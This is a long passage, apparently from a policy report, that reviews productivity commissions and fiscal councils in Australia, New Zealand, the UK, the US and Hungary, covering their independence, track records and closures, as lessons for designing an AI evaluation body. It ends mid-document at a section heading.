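The Australian Parliament's *Productivity Commission Act 1998*, described here as amended to 2015, sets the present rules. The commission has a chair and between four and eleven other commissioners. The Governor-General, who represents the head of state, appoints them on the government's recommendation for terms of up to five years. The government can remove them only on listed grounds, such as misbehaviour, incapacity or bankruptcy. It can also reappoint them, which gives a commissioner near the end of a term some reason to avoid displeasing ministers. At least one commissioner must have experience of environmental matters, at least one of the social effects of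 economic change, and at least one of working in industry.

The Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, sends the commission a question with published terms of reference. The commission advertises the inquiry, visits interested parties and publishes a paper on what it sees as the main issues. Anyone may make a written submission, and the commission may hold hearings. It then publishes a draft report, takes further submissions and usually holds more hearings before it sends a final report to the Treasurer. The Treasurer must present the report to each house of Parliament within 25 of its sitting days. Parliament sits for only part of the year, so this can take months.

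Banks (2015), in *Institutions to promote pro-productivity policies*, writes that most inquiries benefited greatly from comments on their drafts, which usually led the commission to change its final report. Governments also learned from the reaction to drafts which options would cause them trouble. Gary Banks chaired the commission from 1998 to 2012, so he knows the procedure well but is not a neutral judge of it.

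The Act is weaker than Banks's description suggests. It makes hearings and drafts compulsory only if the minister requires them, although Banks describes them as obligations. The minister can amend or withdraw a question at any time before receiving the final report. Withdrawing it after a draft is public would look like suppression, and that risk is probably a better safeguard than the Act. The government replies to reports by convention and has no legal duty to do so. If the minister asks for advice instead of an inquiry, the minister decides whether to publish it.

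The commission's chair can also demand documents and written statements, and anyone who deliberately refuses risks up to six months in prison. It is a crime to threaten or punish people for giving the commission evidence, which could matter a great deal to an AI company's employees. But the power to demand documents mainly applies when the minister has ordered hearings, so the commission could not use it in a study of AI and employment that it started itself.

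Own-initiative work is limited to research. These studies have smaller budgets and no full public consultation, and the commission avoids making formal recommendations in them. Holthouse adds that their subjects had to fit four broad themes set by the government. Banks defends the limit, arguing that a body free to comment on any policy would soon provoke the government into abolishing it, and that a government which has asked a question is obliged to listen to the answer. OTA's experience supports the first point, since Congress disliked Russell Peterson's attempt to set priorities. But the limit also lets a minister avoid an awkward subject by never asking about it.

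One rule in the Act is worth copying for anyone who expects to rely on forecasts. If a report uses formal economic modelling, the commission must run at least two models and publish their assumptions and results. If that isn't practicable, it must appoint an independent panel to examine the modelling and report the panel's views.

The government gives the commission an allocation, which the commission divides among its own projects. Banks considers this essential, because bodies that depended on work commissioned by outsiders had lost credibility. He put the staff at around 200 until shortly before 2015. The Productivity Commission now accepts, in *How we operate*, that the government largely determines its work programme. In November 2023 the government published a statement of its expectations, including that the commission take the government's policy priorities into account.

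### Banks's five criteria

Banks draws on this history to propose five minimum requirements for a body that advises on productivity:

- It can produce its own research and analysis.
- It has a connection to the processes in which government makes decisions.
- Its mandate covers effects on the whole economy.
- It has enough independence to resist special interests.
- Its procedures and publications are open to consultation and scrutiny.

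Most of these features overlap with credibility, relevance and legitimacy. The whole-economy mandate is different because it settles in advance whose gains and losses count. It was a good remedy for a board that had considered only producers. But a policy can raise national income while leaving particular towns worse off for years, so a body with this mandate needs a way to report who loses.

Banks also rated other kinds of organisation against the criteria, from think tanks to central banks' research units, and acknowledged that the ratings were subjective. The criteria closely resemble the strengths his former commission advertises, so its high marks are not an independent finding, though the criteria may still be sound.

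### What influence it has had

According to Banks, governments accepted most of the commission's recommendations on industry assistance, which fell greatly over time. They also generally accepted its advice on governing public utilities and regulating infrastructure. Its record on social and environmental policy is more mixed, because governments consider more than efficiency in those areas. Even so, Banks credits the commission with influencing policy on aged care, disability support, housing and gambling. The commission has since worked on AI as well.

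Holthouse reaches a similar but more cautious view, though the study relies partly on the commission's own publications. Governments never acted on many of the recommendations, and adopted others years later in modified form, sometimes after a change of government. The most persuasive evidence comes from politicians. Paul Keating, who announced the 1988 tariff cuts as Treasurer, later said the Industries Assistance Commission had supplied their intellectual foundations. The Labor Party promised in the 1990s to abolish the new Productivity Commission, but eventually accepted an amended bill. In office, it introduced paid parental leave and disability insurance, both of which the commission had studied.

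Supporters often cite the commission's own 2005 estimate that higher productivity and lower prices in infrastructure industries had raised Australia's GDP by about 2.5 per cent. Banks attributes the gain to reforms that the commission had advocated. The estimate concerns the reforms, not the commission's part in them. A separate inquiry under Fred Hilmer had also recommended competition reforms, and the federal and state governments had to carry them out. Crediting the commission with the full 2.5 per cent assumes that none of the gain would have happened without it.

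Anderson, writing from outside the commission, also views the reforms favourably. He associates three decades of faster growth with deregulation, privatisation, a flexible exchange rate and the end of protection. Trade reform was one part of the government programme he describes, so his account doesn't isolate the commission's contribution either.

### The case against it

Jones is the commission's main academic critic. He argues that a small group of like-minded economists took over the Tariff Board and passed a narrow free-market outlook on to its successors. He says they assumed the market would handle the movement of workers out of declining industries. In early 1974 the Labor government moved to abolish import quotas on textile yarn and clothing. Imports rose quickly, and four plants in the Victorian towns of Wangaratta and Benalla closed or cut back, eliminating more than 200 jobs.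 The government had to set up a compensation scheme.

Parliament widened the commission's guidelines in 1978 to require it to consider the costs of adjustment, but a government review under the industrialist John Uhrig concluded in 1983 that it had still not done so properly. The review reported a widespread view in industry that the commission "has a closed mind". A clothing union and the Department of Industrial Relations said that the commission had ignored information they supplied about how workers adjusted. The 1978 amendment failed because the chairman and staff did not want to work that way, whereas they had already wanted the change when a new mandate transformed the Tariff Board in 1973.

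Internal dissent had little effect. In 1984 the commission reported on computers, machine tools and robots, and recommended that Australia buy new technology from abroad and keep making the things it already made well. One commissioner, J.L. Sheaffer, dissented at length, arguing that local research and skills build on one another, so a country that develops technology also adopts it faster. The commission published his dissent in the report, but Jones says it changed nothing. Governments are now having much the same argument about whether to build their own AI industries.

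Jones also objects to the commission's near-monopoly. The commission absorbed two other advisory bodies, the Economic Planning Advisory Commission and the Bureau of Industry Economics, when the government created it in the 1990s. Jones thought the Bureau had understood heavy engineering far better than the commission did. Without such rivals, informed people within government are less likely to challenge one organisation's mistaken assumption.

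Jones himself believes governments should actively develop industries. Most of his detailed evidence concerns the 1970s and 1980s, and he calls a favourable 1999 report on competition policy in rural areas a foregone conclusion without showing that it was. But a government review also made his charge about adjustment costs. He attributes the problem to the economists' shared training and beliefs rather than to capture by any industry.

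### Why counting accepted recommendations misleads

Evaluation bodies often report how many of their recommendations governments accept. Banks calls this a basic indicator of influence, but it is a poor measure of a body's worth. Before the 1960s the Tariff Board recommended the tariffs that ministers and manufacturers wanted, so it would probably have scored higher than the commission that replaced it. The 1974 report on cars would count as a failure by this measure, although later governments cut protection substantially.

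The acceptance rate also depends on which questions governments refer, and they may choose subjects on which they already want to act. An adviser can raise the rate by recommending only what ministers are likely to accept. Banks says that after some early rejections the commission began to offer fall-back options alongside its preferred policy. That may have been practical or a retreat, and the acceptance rate would rise in either case. Ministers can also have good reasons to refuse sound advice, for instance because they care more than the commission does about who loses.

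A better test would be whether the analysis was right, whether people on several sides used it, and whether it changed decisions. Ideally, outsiders would judge this after some years. The New Zealand Productivity Commission's *Evaluation* page, for example, reports the results of an independent evaluation of the commission's performance.

### The closure of New Zealand's commission

New Zealand passed a law in 2010 to create a commission modelled on Australia's, and it opened the following year. The small free-market ACT Party had made the commission a condition of its support for a National Party government, and the Labour opposition also backed it. The commission had about twenty staff and cost roughly NZ$6 million a year. In 2015 Banks wrote that it already had a strong reputation for research and consultation.

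In 2020 a Labour finance minister appointed Ganesh Nana to chair the New Zealand Productivity Commission and widened its mandate to include social issues and well-being. Nana's former consultancy had costed Labour's policies in 2017. According to interest.co.nz's *Ministers refused to make contact or accept briefings from the Productivity Commission*, many staff resigned after he arrived, and a consultancy's review blamed both a poor handover and the broader remit. Critics on the right complained that the commission had drifted away from productivity. David Seymour, ACT's leader, said it was working on "nebulous concepts like loneliness, inclusion and identity", according to RNZ's *Productivity Commission head hits out at 'cruel' and 'thoughtless' way it has been axed* (2024). Nana replied that the government of the day had chosen every commissioner, and that his critics should argue about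 the economics.

National returned to power in late 2023 with ACT as a partner, and their coalition agreement included closing the New Zealand Productivity Commission. The commission's staff learned this from the media. The government introduced the repeal bill at the end of January 2024 and passed it under urgency, which left no time for a parliamentary committee to examine it. The *New Zealand Productivity Commission Act Repeal Act 2024* became law on 5 February, and the commission closed on 29 February.

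Seymour told Parliament that the closure was "not, in any way, an indictment on the quality of the work", according to RNZ's *Legislative year begins with ending Productivity Commission* (2024). He argued that governments had ignored good advice, such as the commission's 2012 report on housing, and should now concentrate on acting on it. The money saved would help pay for a new Ministry for Regulation, which he would run. But the ministry has not replaced the commission, as its *Building up from establishment phase with a big job to do* makes clear. A ministry answers to its minister, so it could not have done the same job.

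The New Zealand government had little analysis to support its decision to close the Productivity Commission. The Treasury's *New Zealand Productivity Commission Act Repeal Bill* (2024), an official disclosure statement, lists no review of the commission, no estimate of the costs and benefits of closing it, and no consultation outside government. The cabinet had suspended the usual requirement for an impact assessment for bills of this kind. The bill's stated purpose was to free money for better regulation.

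James Shaw, a Green MP, proposed keeping the commission with two changes. An independent committee would nominate commissioners, and the government would have to respond to each recommendation within a reasonable time and justify any disagreement. The second change directly addressed Seymour's complaint that governments ignored the commission's advice.

The economist Michael Reddell, a former central bank official who supported the closure, gave a blunter explanation for it in *Goodbye to the Productivity Commission* (2024), on his blog Croaking Cassandra. The new government could not remove the existing commissioners, whom he considered left-wing or inexpert, and he doubted Seymour's claim that the decision had nothing to do with Nana. If Reddell is right, the commissioners' security of tenure made abolition more attractive, because it was the only quick way to remove them. He also thought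 ministers had long got round the commission's independence by choosing sympathetic commissioners and topics unlikely to cause trouble.

He also gave scale as a reason. Two earlier New Zealand advisory councils had not lasted, despite some useful work, and he doubted that a small commission near the Treasury's offices could consistently add much. Australia's commission has many more staff, enough to build up expertise, and much of it is in Melbourne, which attracts economists who don't want to live in Canberra.

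Banks concluded in 2015 that a statute was critically important to a standing body's survival. He contrasted the Australian commission with a body in the state of Victoria, which had no statute and was easy to abolish. New Zealand's commission had a statute, but the commission lasted about a month after the repeal bill appeared. A statute protects a body only to the extent that the statute is hard to repeal. New Zealand's Parliament has a single chamber, which a governing coalition normally controls. In Australia, both houses must agree to a repeal, and the 1998 Act passed the Senate only after Labor won amendments.

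### Temporary commissions, European boards and the OECD's comparisons

Denmark and Norway set up temporary commissions. Denmark's, created in 2012, had its own secretariat and drew its members from senior people in business and universities. It first studied the causes of the country's weak productivity, then examined particular sectors in turn, and published interim papers for discussion. Banks reports that its findings were influential and that Danes continued to debate them. Norway's commission followed in 2014 and included the chair of the Danish one. It had a year to diagnose the problem and another to propose policies. The finance ministry funded it and various ministries supplied its staff, so it depended on the departments whose policies it might criticise.

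Such commissions are good at setting an agenda. Banks thinks that their breadth leaves less room for detailed work and for persuading the people whom a contentious reform would affect. As a compromise, he suggests a standing body, created by law, whose mandate ends after three to five years unless the government renews it following an independent review. That would reduce the political risk of setting one up. It would also let ministers close an unwelcome body simply by not renewing it.

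In 2016 the EU recommended that countries using the euro set up national productivity boards. Some gave the job to existing organisations, as Germany did with its Council of Economic Experts. Pilat (2023), in *The Rise of Pro-Productivity Institutions*, reviewed the work of ten national commissions and boards, eight of them in EU countries. Their mandates, independence and resources differed considerably, but their analysis and recommendations had much in common. Because they faced similar problems, such as slow growth and the pandemic, and broadly agreed about what drives productivity, their agreement is weak evidence that each reached its conclusions independently.

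The best-known comparison of such bodies, *Pro-Productivity Institutions* (Dougherty and Renda, 2017), came out of work at the OECD. It examines ten bodies, including advisory councils, standing inquiry bodies and temporary task forces. It concludes that well-designed bodies can improve policy-making and public debate, and that it helps to concentrate expertise in one independent, skilled and respected organisation. Bodies outside government had more freedom to challenge vested interests, while those inside it could more easily help ministers to experiment.

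Ten case studies cannot show that such bodies raise productivity. The studies had no comparison group of similar countries without one and, as with fiscal councils, the governments that set up these bodies may already have been more careful. Ten bodies are also too few to separate the effect of a body's design from that of its country's politics. New Zealand closed its commission seven years after the comparison, so the closure is not covered.

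A later OECD working paper, *Pro-Productivity institutions at work*, emphasizes analytical independence and access to data about individual firms and workers. National averages can hide differences between firms that adopt a technology and competitors that do not. A body evaluating AI would need that kind of data, as well as AI companies' records of how people use their products.

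## Fiscal councils and their record

A fiscal council's work is easier to measure than a productivity commission's because outsiders can soon check a budget forecast, while it may take ten years for a government to be willing to act on a commission's advice. Economists have compared forecasts with outcomes to study governments' own forecasting record and, more recently, whether a council improves it.

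### Why governments forecast too much growth

A finance ministry has to estimate next year's tax revenue before ministers can decide what to spend, and revenue depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. An optimistic growth forecast therefore lets a government make more promises without saying how it will fund them. In an economy of $3,000 billion that pays 40 per cent of its income in tax, growth of 1.5 per cent instead of a forecast 2.5 per cent leaves national income $30 billion lower than planned and revenue about $12 billion lower. By then ministers have announced the spending, so the government borrows the difference.

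Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist, measured this habit in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), which compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. They were most optimistic in booms, which they expected to last. Euro-area governments, which had promised to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, were more optimistic than others. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found the most optimism among euro-area governments that had already broken the limit and kept forecasting a quick improvement.

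Some optimism could be honest. Suppose a country has a 90 per cent chance of growing by 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a recession that shrinks it by 3 per cent. A forecaster who publishes the most likely figure will say 2 per cent, but growth over many such years will average 1.5 per cent. The forecasts will be half a point too high on average, even though the forecaster wasn't trying to please anyone. But rare recessions don't explain why governments that had broken a limit were more optimistic than governments that had not.

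Chile was an exception in Frankel's data. In the early 2000s its government had panels of outside experts estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms.

### Separating bias from ordinary error

A forecast can be wrong because the future is hard to predict or because the forecaster is biased. Two averages of the errors distinguish these causes. Suppose a ministry forecasts growth for four years. Each year's error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

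| Year | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 2.45 | 2.0 | +0.45 | 0.5 |

The average error, 0.45 points, measures bias. The average absolute error, 0.5 points, measures how far off the forecasts were, regardless of direction. The two are nearly equal because almost all of this ministry's error was in the same direction. A second forecaster who predicted 2.3, 1.5, 3.0 and 1.2 for the same years would also have an average absolute error of 0.5 but an average error of zero, making that forecaster equally inaccurate but unbiased.

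If the first ministry had corrected its bias by taking 0.45 points off every forecast, its average absolute error would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.35 points. The rest is ordinary error that an honest forecaster would also make.

Four years of forecasts are too few to show that a ministry leans towards optimism. The errors vary so much from year to year that their average of 0.45 is only about two standard errors from zero, and with four observations the usual statistical test requires a little over three. A council needs a longer record or data from several countries. It also needs to allow for shocks such as a pandemic, which makes forecasters everywhere look optimistic in the same year.

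Statistical bias, meaning errors that tend in one direction, doesn't prove a political motive. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes no spending promises, spent much of the 2010s forecasting a recovery in productivity that did not happen. An independent forecaster can be wrong in the same direction for years because it expects past trends to return. Any productivity forecast now also includes a judgement about AI, which could make estimates too high or too low for years.

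### Producing, checking and costing

Fiscal councils are meant "to make it harder for governments to fool the public", according to contributors to VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy. Councils do this in three main ways.

The OBR produces the official forecast itself. According to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry, only the Belgian and Dutch planning bureaus do the same. A 2011 law puts a chair and two other members in charge. They must publish two five-year forecasts a year, judge whether the government is on course to meet its own budget rules, and assess once a year how accurate their earlier forecasts were. The law gives them a right to all the government information they reasonably need and lets them require officials to explain it. But it forbids them to examine the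 effects of alternative policies, so the OBR cannot cost an opposition party's plans.

Hungary's Fiscal Council reviews the budget that the finance ministry writes. *Nem talált kivetnivalót a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács* (Székely 2026) describes the council's October 2026 review of the 2027 budget. The council compared the ministry's growth forecasts, 1.7 per cent for 2026 and 2.4 per cent for 2027, with those of private forecasters and found them slightly below the middle of the range. It named the weak world economy as a risk. It also warned that the planned deficit of 4.9 per cent of GDP would comply with EU law only if EU governments approved Hungary's new medium-term plan. The members agreed unanimously to raise no fundamental objection. Checking forecasts takes fewer staff than making them, but a council that only checks them starts from the ministry's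 figures.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, is best known for estimating what bills would cost. Its estimates usually look ten years ahead and compare each bill with a baseline in which current law continues. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation does most of the tax analysis. Cost estimates are CBO's most contested numbers, and they are harder to check than growth forecasts because nobody can observe what the deficit would have been without the new law. CBO's accuracy record is therefore least helpful for judging these estimates.

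*Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the International Monetary Fund's dataset, which contains 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Fewer than half of the countries with numerical budget rules have a council, however. About four in five councils assess official forecasts, but only between three and four in ten prepare their own forecasts or estimate the cost of policies.

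### International standards

In 2014 the OECD's member governments adopted a *Recommendation on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, with 22 principles under nine headings. The first heading is local ownership. It recommends that a council have support from across the political spectrum and that countries not simply copy a foreign model. Governments should choose a council's leaders on merit, without regard to party. The law should set the leaders' terms, which preferably don't follow the electoral cycle, and the grounds and process for dismissing them. Councils should hire their own staff and have a clear legal mandate, within which they can publish analysis on their own initiative.

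In its non-binding principles, the OECD recommends that a fiscal council's funding match its mandate, and suggests multiyear commitments as an extra protection. Under the principles, parliament should have time to use the council's reports. The law should guarantee the council access to government information, and the council should publish its work in its own name, with data and methods, free of charge. Outside experts should evaluate the council.

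The EU's Directive 2024/1265 does bind member states, which had until the end of 2025 to put it into national law. Its minimum standards are:

- Governments appoint members for their experience and competence, through transparent procedures.
- The institution takes no instructions from budget authorities or anyone else, and can speak publicly about its findings in good time.
- It has adequate and stable resources of its own, and timely access to the information it needs.
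- Independent evaluators review it regularly.

The directive also requires an independent institution to produce, assess or endorse the economic forecasts behind the budget, and normally to monitor compliance with national budget rules. If the government does not follow one of these assessments, it must publicly explain why within two months. Officials call this "comply or explain". The Australian Productivity Commission's reports have never carried a duty to respond by a deadline. Governments took a long time to accept the directive's duty. The European Commission had proposed a similar one in a draft of December 2017.

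Requiring a government to respond to its fiscal council does not ensure a good response. Alonso and colleagues write that councils may have little effect on budgets when their role is limited to consultation or comply-or-explain rules.

### Whether councils improve forecasts

The most useful statistical study is the IMF's *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), which used forecasts that 27 EU countries had sent to the European Commission since 1999. It defined the forecast error as the forecast made one year ahead minus the estimate published a year after the event.

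On raw averages, official forecasts were more accurate where a fiscal council existed. Growth forecasts were too optimistic with or without a council, but by a little over 0.1 percentage points less with one. For the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments, the average error was lower by about 0.7 per cent of GDP. Absolute errors were also smaller, by roughly half a point for growth and three-quarters of a point for the budget.

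These averages could mislead, because most councils opened after the financial crisis of 2008, and some of the worst forecasting errors ever came during it. Beetsma and colleagues therefore estimated a regression of this form:

error = country effect + year effect + α × (strength of budget rules) + β × (council exists) + other factors

The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as a tradition of cautious budgeting, and the year effect removes shocks that hit every country at once. The coefficient β is then a difference-in-differences estimate of a council's effect, similar to the comparison in Ban and colleagues' study of House committees.

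Most of the apparent benefit for growth forecasts disappeared. A council was associated with 0.34 points less optimism, but the standard error was 0.29, so the true effect could easily be zero. Growth forecasts were also no more precise, with a slightly larger estimated absolute error when there was a council. For the primary balance, optimism fell by 0.74 points with a standard error of 0.53, which is also too uncertain to rely on. The clearest result was that, in the main version, a council was associated with an average absolute error in budget forecasts 1.1 points of GDP smaller, a reduction of about two-thirds of the average error across the whole sample. That estimate was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, a lenient threshold.

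Beetsma and colleagues offer a sensible reason for the difference between growth and budget forecasts. Banks, the IMF and many others forecast growth, so a ministry that strays too far from them looks foolish. Far fewer people have the data to forecast the government's own accounts, and a council breaks the government's near-monopoly on those forecasts. If they are right, an AI evaluation body would add most where only companies have the figures, and least where many economists already work from public statistics.

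The study also found that stronger budget rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, as Frankel had found for the euro area. Rules that require a government to promise a low deficit give it a reason to forecast one. The abstract reports an association between having a fiscal council and obeying the rules more often, but it calls all of the evidence tentative.

### Who chooses to have a council

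Governments that create councils may already have been the more careful forecasters, which economists call a selection problem. Alonso and colleagues found a sign of this when they scored the design of countries' councils and the strength of their budget rules. The two scores had a correlation of 0.55, so countries that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other.

The country effect in the regression deals with part of this problem, since a permanently careful country is careful both before and after it creates a council. But it cannot separate the council's effect from other changes made at the same time. A new finance minister might improve the forecasts and create a council in the same year, and the regression would attribute the minister's improvements to the council.

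A crisis can also make a fiscal council look more effective than it is, even if the government is not especially prudent. In 2010 the cost of rescuing its banks pushed Ireland's deficit above 30 per cent of GDP, which no ordinary forecast would have predicted. Ireland's council opened in 2011, and forecasting errors were bound to shrink after 2010 with or without it. The estimated improvement of 1.1 points seems large for small bodies that mostly comment on other people's numbers, and some of it may come from cases like Ireland's.

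Economists would ideally compare countries that had to create a council with countries that were free not to. EU law came close to allowing that comparison, because from 2011 it pushed governments to have independent bodies that many would not have chosen. Beetsma and colleagues tried to separate these councils from those that countries created on their own initiative, but the sample was too small to give a reliable answer. They also looked for a factor that would lead a country to create a council without directly affecting its forecasts, and found none.

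They also could not show that any one feature of a council mattered more than the others when they measured legal independence or protected budgets instead of just whether a council existed. So the OECD's principles and the EU's minimum standards rest on experience and reasoning. These may well be right, but nobody has shown statistically that, say, multi-year funding improves a council's work.

Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a council that is independent on paper is also independent in practice. Hungary is an example of a wide gap between formal and actual independence.

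### Hungary after 2010

Hungary's parliament passed a law in 2008 creating a Fiscal Council, which began work in 2009. George Kopits, a former IMF official, chaired it. He and two other economists had nine-year terms and a staff who could model the budget and estimate the cost of bills. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. The council criticised the new government's budget plans, including the rushed legislation and the lack of information behind them. Parliament then cut nearly all of the council's funding, and the staff lost their jobs.

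The government kept the council's name but replaced its members with the head of the central bank, the head of the national audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president. Two of the three had another demanding job, and none had the old council's staff. The constitution that followed gave this much weaker body a veto over the budget, a power that Kopits's council never had.

The council therefore became stronger on paper. Alonso and colleagues' scoring system gives its highest mark for influence on the budget process to a council that can stall the budget, so Hungary's veto would have earned that mark. The dataset behind Beetsma and colleagues' study lists a single Hungarian council that started in 2009. A researcher who checks only whether a council exists would treat Kopits's team and its replacement as the same institution.

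Gábor Horváth, the council's present chair, has explained that it could veto a budget only for breaking the formal debt rule and could not consider economic or tax policy. *Újabb ütést vitt be a Tisza* (Tóbiás, 2026), an article about the latest reform, quotes him.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in 2026 and won a constitutional majority, according to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a review by the Polish research centre OSW. In July the new government proposed to end the fiscal council's veto and make its role purely advisory. The same bill would give the council its own budget line under parliament and move the deadline for the annual budget from spring to October, so that ministers and the council could work from more recent data. Hungary's official gazette published the related constitutional amendment on 18 July, according to Simon's *Kihirdették a Magyar Közlönyben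 a 17. Alaptörvény-módosítást* (2026).

This is probably a good exchange for an evaluation body, since stable funding for analysts is more useful than a veto that nobody can use without analysis. But the reform is unfinished. Portfolio's *Döntött a kormány* (2026) reports that the finance minister set up a working group in September to review the whole budget framework, including the council's structure, and to report by 30 November. An official from the ministry whose budgets the council checks leads the group. In October 2026, one of the council's three members was Mihály Varga, the central bank governor, who had been Orbán's finance minister until 2025.

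New Zealand closed its productivity commission with an ordinary majority. Hungary's constitution required a two-thirds vote of parliament, but that threshold gave no protection in 2010 because one party held two-thirds of the seats.

### The Congressional Budget Office in 2025 and 2026

CBO has little legal independence. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by passing a resolution. Congress also sets CBO's funding every year. Phillip Swagel, an economist who served in George W. Bush's Treasury, has been director since 2019.

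People in both parties have opposed Phillip Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In 2021, after CBO published an unwelcome estimate of the effects of a higher minimum wage, some Senate Democratic staff pushed to dismiss him and drew up a list of replacements, according to Washington Monthly (2025). Democratic leaders refused. In 2023 House Republicans and Senate Democrats recommended him for a second term. That term will run until 3 January 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director*.

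The attacks of 2025 came from more senior politicians. In June the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the Republicans' main tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits through 2034. President Trump called CBO "very hostile" and said Democrats ran it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, compared it to "a referee that tries to sack our quarterback". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said it had a long history of being wrong and pointed to its growth projections after the 2017 tax cuts. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, replied that it used the methods Congress required and that its forecasts after 2017 had been correct. Econbrowser's *"First thing we do, let's kill all the beancounters" Part 3* reproduces a press report containing all four statements.

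Thune's charge could at least be checked against evidence. Tax revenue in the early 2020s did exceed CBO's 2018 projections. But inflation, which raises tax receipts, was also far higher than forecasters had expected, so the excess is weak evidence of whether CBO misjudged the tax cuts.

Republican senators got around the estimate by choosing a different baseline for the bill, one that treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, so that extending them appeared to cost nothing. In late June CBO estimated that the Senate's version would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion compared with the senators' baseline. The senators had changed the comparison without affecting CBO's independence or methods. The same thing could happen to an AI body if a minister could decide what counts as "without AI" in a study of jobs.

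In January 2026 House members went further, with a resolution to remove Swagel and a bill to rename the agency the "China Budget Office", both listed on GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office* page, an index to the Congressional Record. Swagel was still in his post that July, when Political Wire's *House Republicans to Huddle with CBO Chief* (2026) relayed a report that a large group of House Republicans would meet him. They were trying to pass another bill without Democratic votes and disagreed about how to pay for it.

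CBO has the fixed place in lawmaking that OTA lacked, so members who dislike its numbers still need them to move a bill. Meeting that need can delay CBO's other work. At a November hearing of the House Budget Committee (2025), Swagel said that CBO had not updated its baseline since 17 January because the big bill had crowded the work out. For 2026, CBO asked Congress for $75.8 million, an increase of 8.2 per cent, with almost 87 per cent of the money going to pay and benefits (*Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*). If Congress ever decides to punish CBO through its budget, the office will have few other costs to cut.

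### The early release of the UK's November 2025 forecast

The OBR's legal protection is stronger. The Treasury Committee must agree before the government appoints or dismisses any of the three people in charge. George Osborne, the chancellor (finance minister) who created the office, gave the committee that veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body".

The OBR was already under pressure in 2025 because the government had left itself little room under its budget rules. In March the OBR forecast that the government would meet its main rule with £9.9 billion to spare, a small margin in a budget of more than a trillion pounds. In the autumn it lowered its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, which alone cut projected revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. When the margin is so small, three economists can seem to force a tax rise by slightly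 changing their view. Ministers had chosen both the rules and the margin, but critics said the OBR had too much power.

On 26 November, before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had begun her budget speech, journalists found the OBR's full forecast on its website, including the measures she was about to announce. OBR staff had uploaded the file in advance to a web address that outsiders could guess from earlier ones, and the site's settings let them open it. An investigation led by the OBR's non-executive members called this the worst failure in the organisation's 15 years. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned on 1 December.

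There was a second dispute at the same time. On 28 November Hughes had written to the Treasury Committee about what the OBR had told the Treasury before the budget. By 31 October its forecast showed the government meeting its main rule with £4.2 billion to spare, even after the productivity downgrade. Reeves had spent the following weeks preparing the public for tax rises, and her opponents accused her of exaggerating the problem. She replied that £4.2 billion was too small a margin. Hughes gave the early release as his reason for leaving, and a leak of budget measures is reason enough. But he left three days after publishing facts that embarrassed the chancellor, and some people will connect the two. The committee can veto a chair's dismissal but cannot stop a chair from resigning.

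The veto gave MPs a say over the successor, but the Treasury took more than six months to nominate one. Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026) reported the choice in late June. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel in July and warned that a future committee would be entitled to ignore any Treasury request to hurry. A government that can't impose its own chair can still leave the post empty, so a deadline for nominations would be a simple remedy.

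In September 2026, after taking evidence from former chairs and foreign experts, the MPs published their report on the OBR's future. According to Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026), they told policymakers to stop blaming the OBR for hard decisions. An AI evaluation body would probably hold companies' confidential records as well as its own unpublished findings. If a badly configured website exposed those records, every company that had supplied them could stop cooperating.

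## What existing commissions and councils have said about AI

Productivity commissions and fiscal councils have already had to estimate the effects of AI. Australia's Productivity Commission spent a year on an inquiry that discussed AI at length, and the official forecasters in the US and UK now account for AI in their growth forecasts.

### The Australian inquiry

In December 2024 the Australian Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission for five inquiries, one for each part of the government's productivity programme. One was on data and digital technology. Chalmers wanted reforms that could "materially boost Australia's productivity growth", and told the commission to measure the benefits where possible, including how households would share them. His terms of reference did not mention AI, but the commission chose to cover it, along with copyright, access to data, privacy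 law and digital financial reporting.

The Productivity Commission invited ideas in January 2025, published an interim report in August and received more than 700 submissions in reply. Two commissioners, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, signed the final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 10 December, and the commission released it on 19 December.

The Act requires commissioners to disclose interests that could conflict with their duties. King disclosed that he was leading an official review of the law on sharing government data, and that he was a part-time professor at Monash University and associated with its business school's Digital Lab. He did not state who funds the lab. The duty covers only commissioners. A commercial law firm, King & Wood Mallesons, hosted the inquiry's roundtable on copyright, and the commission thanked the firm without listing any clients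 who had a stake in the outcome.

### Where the 2.3 and 4.3 per cent came from

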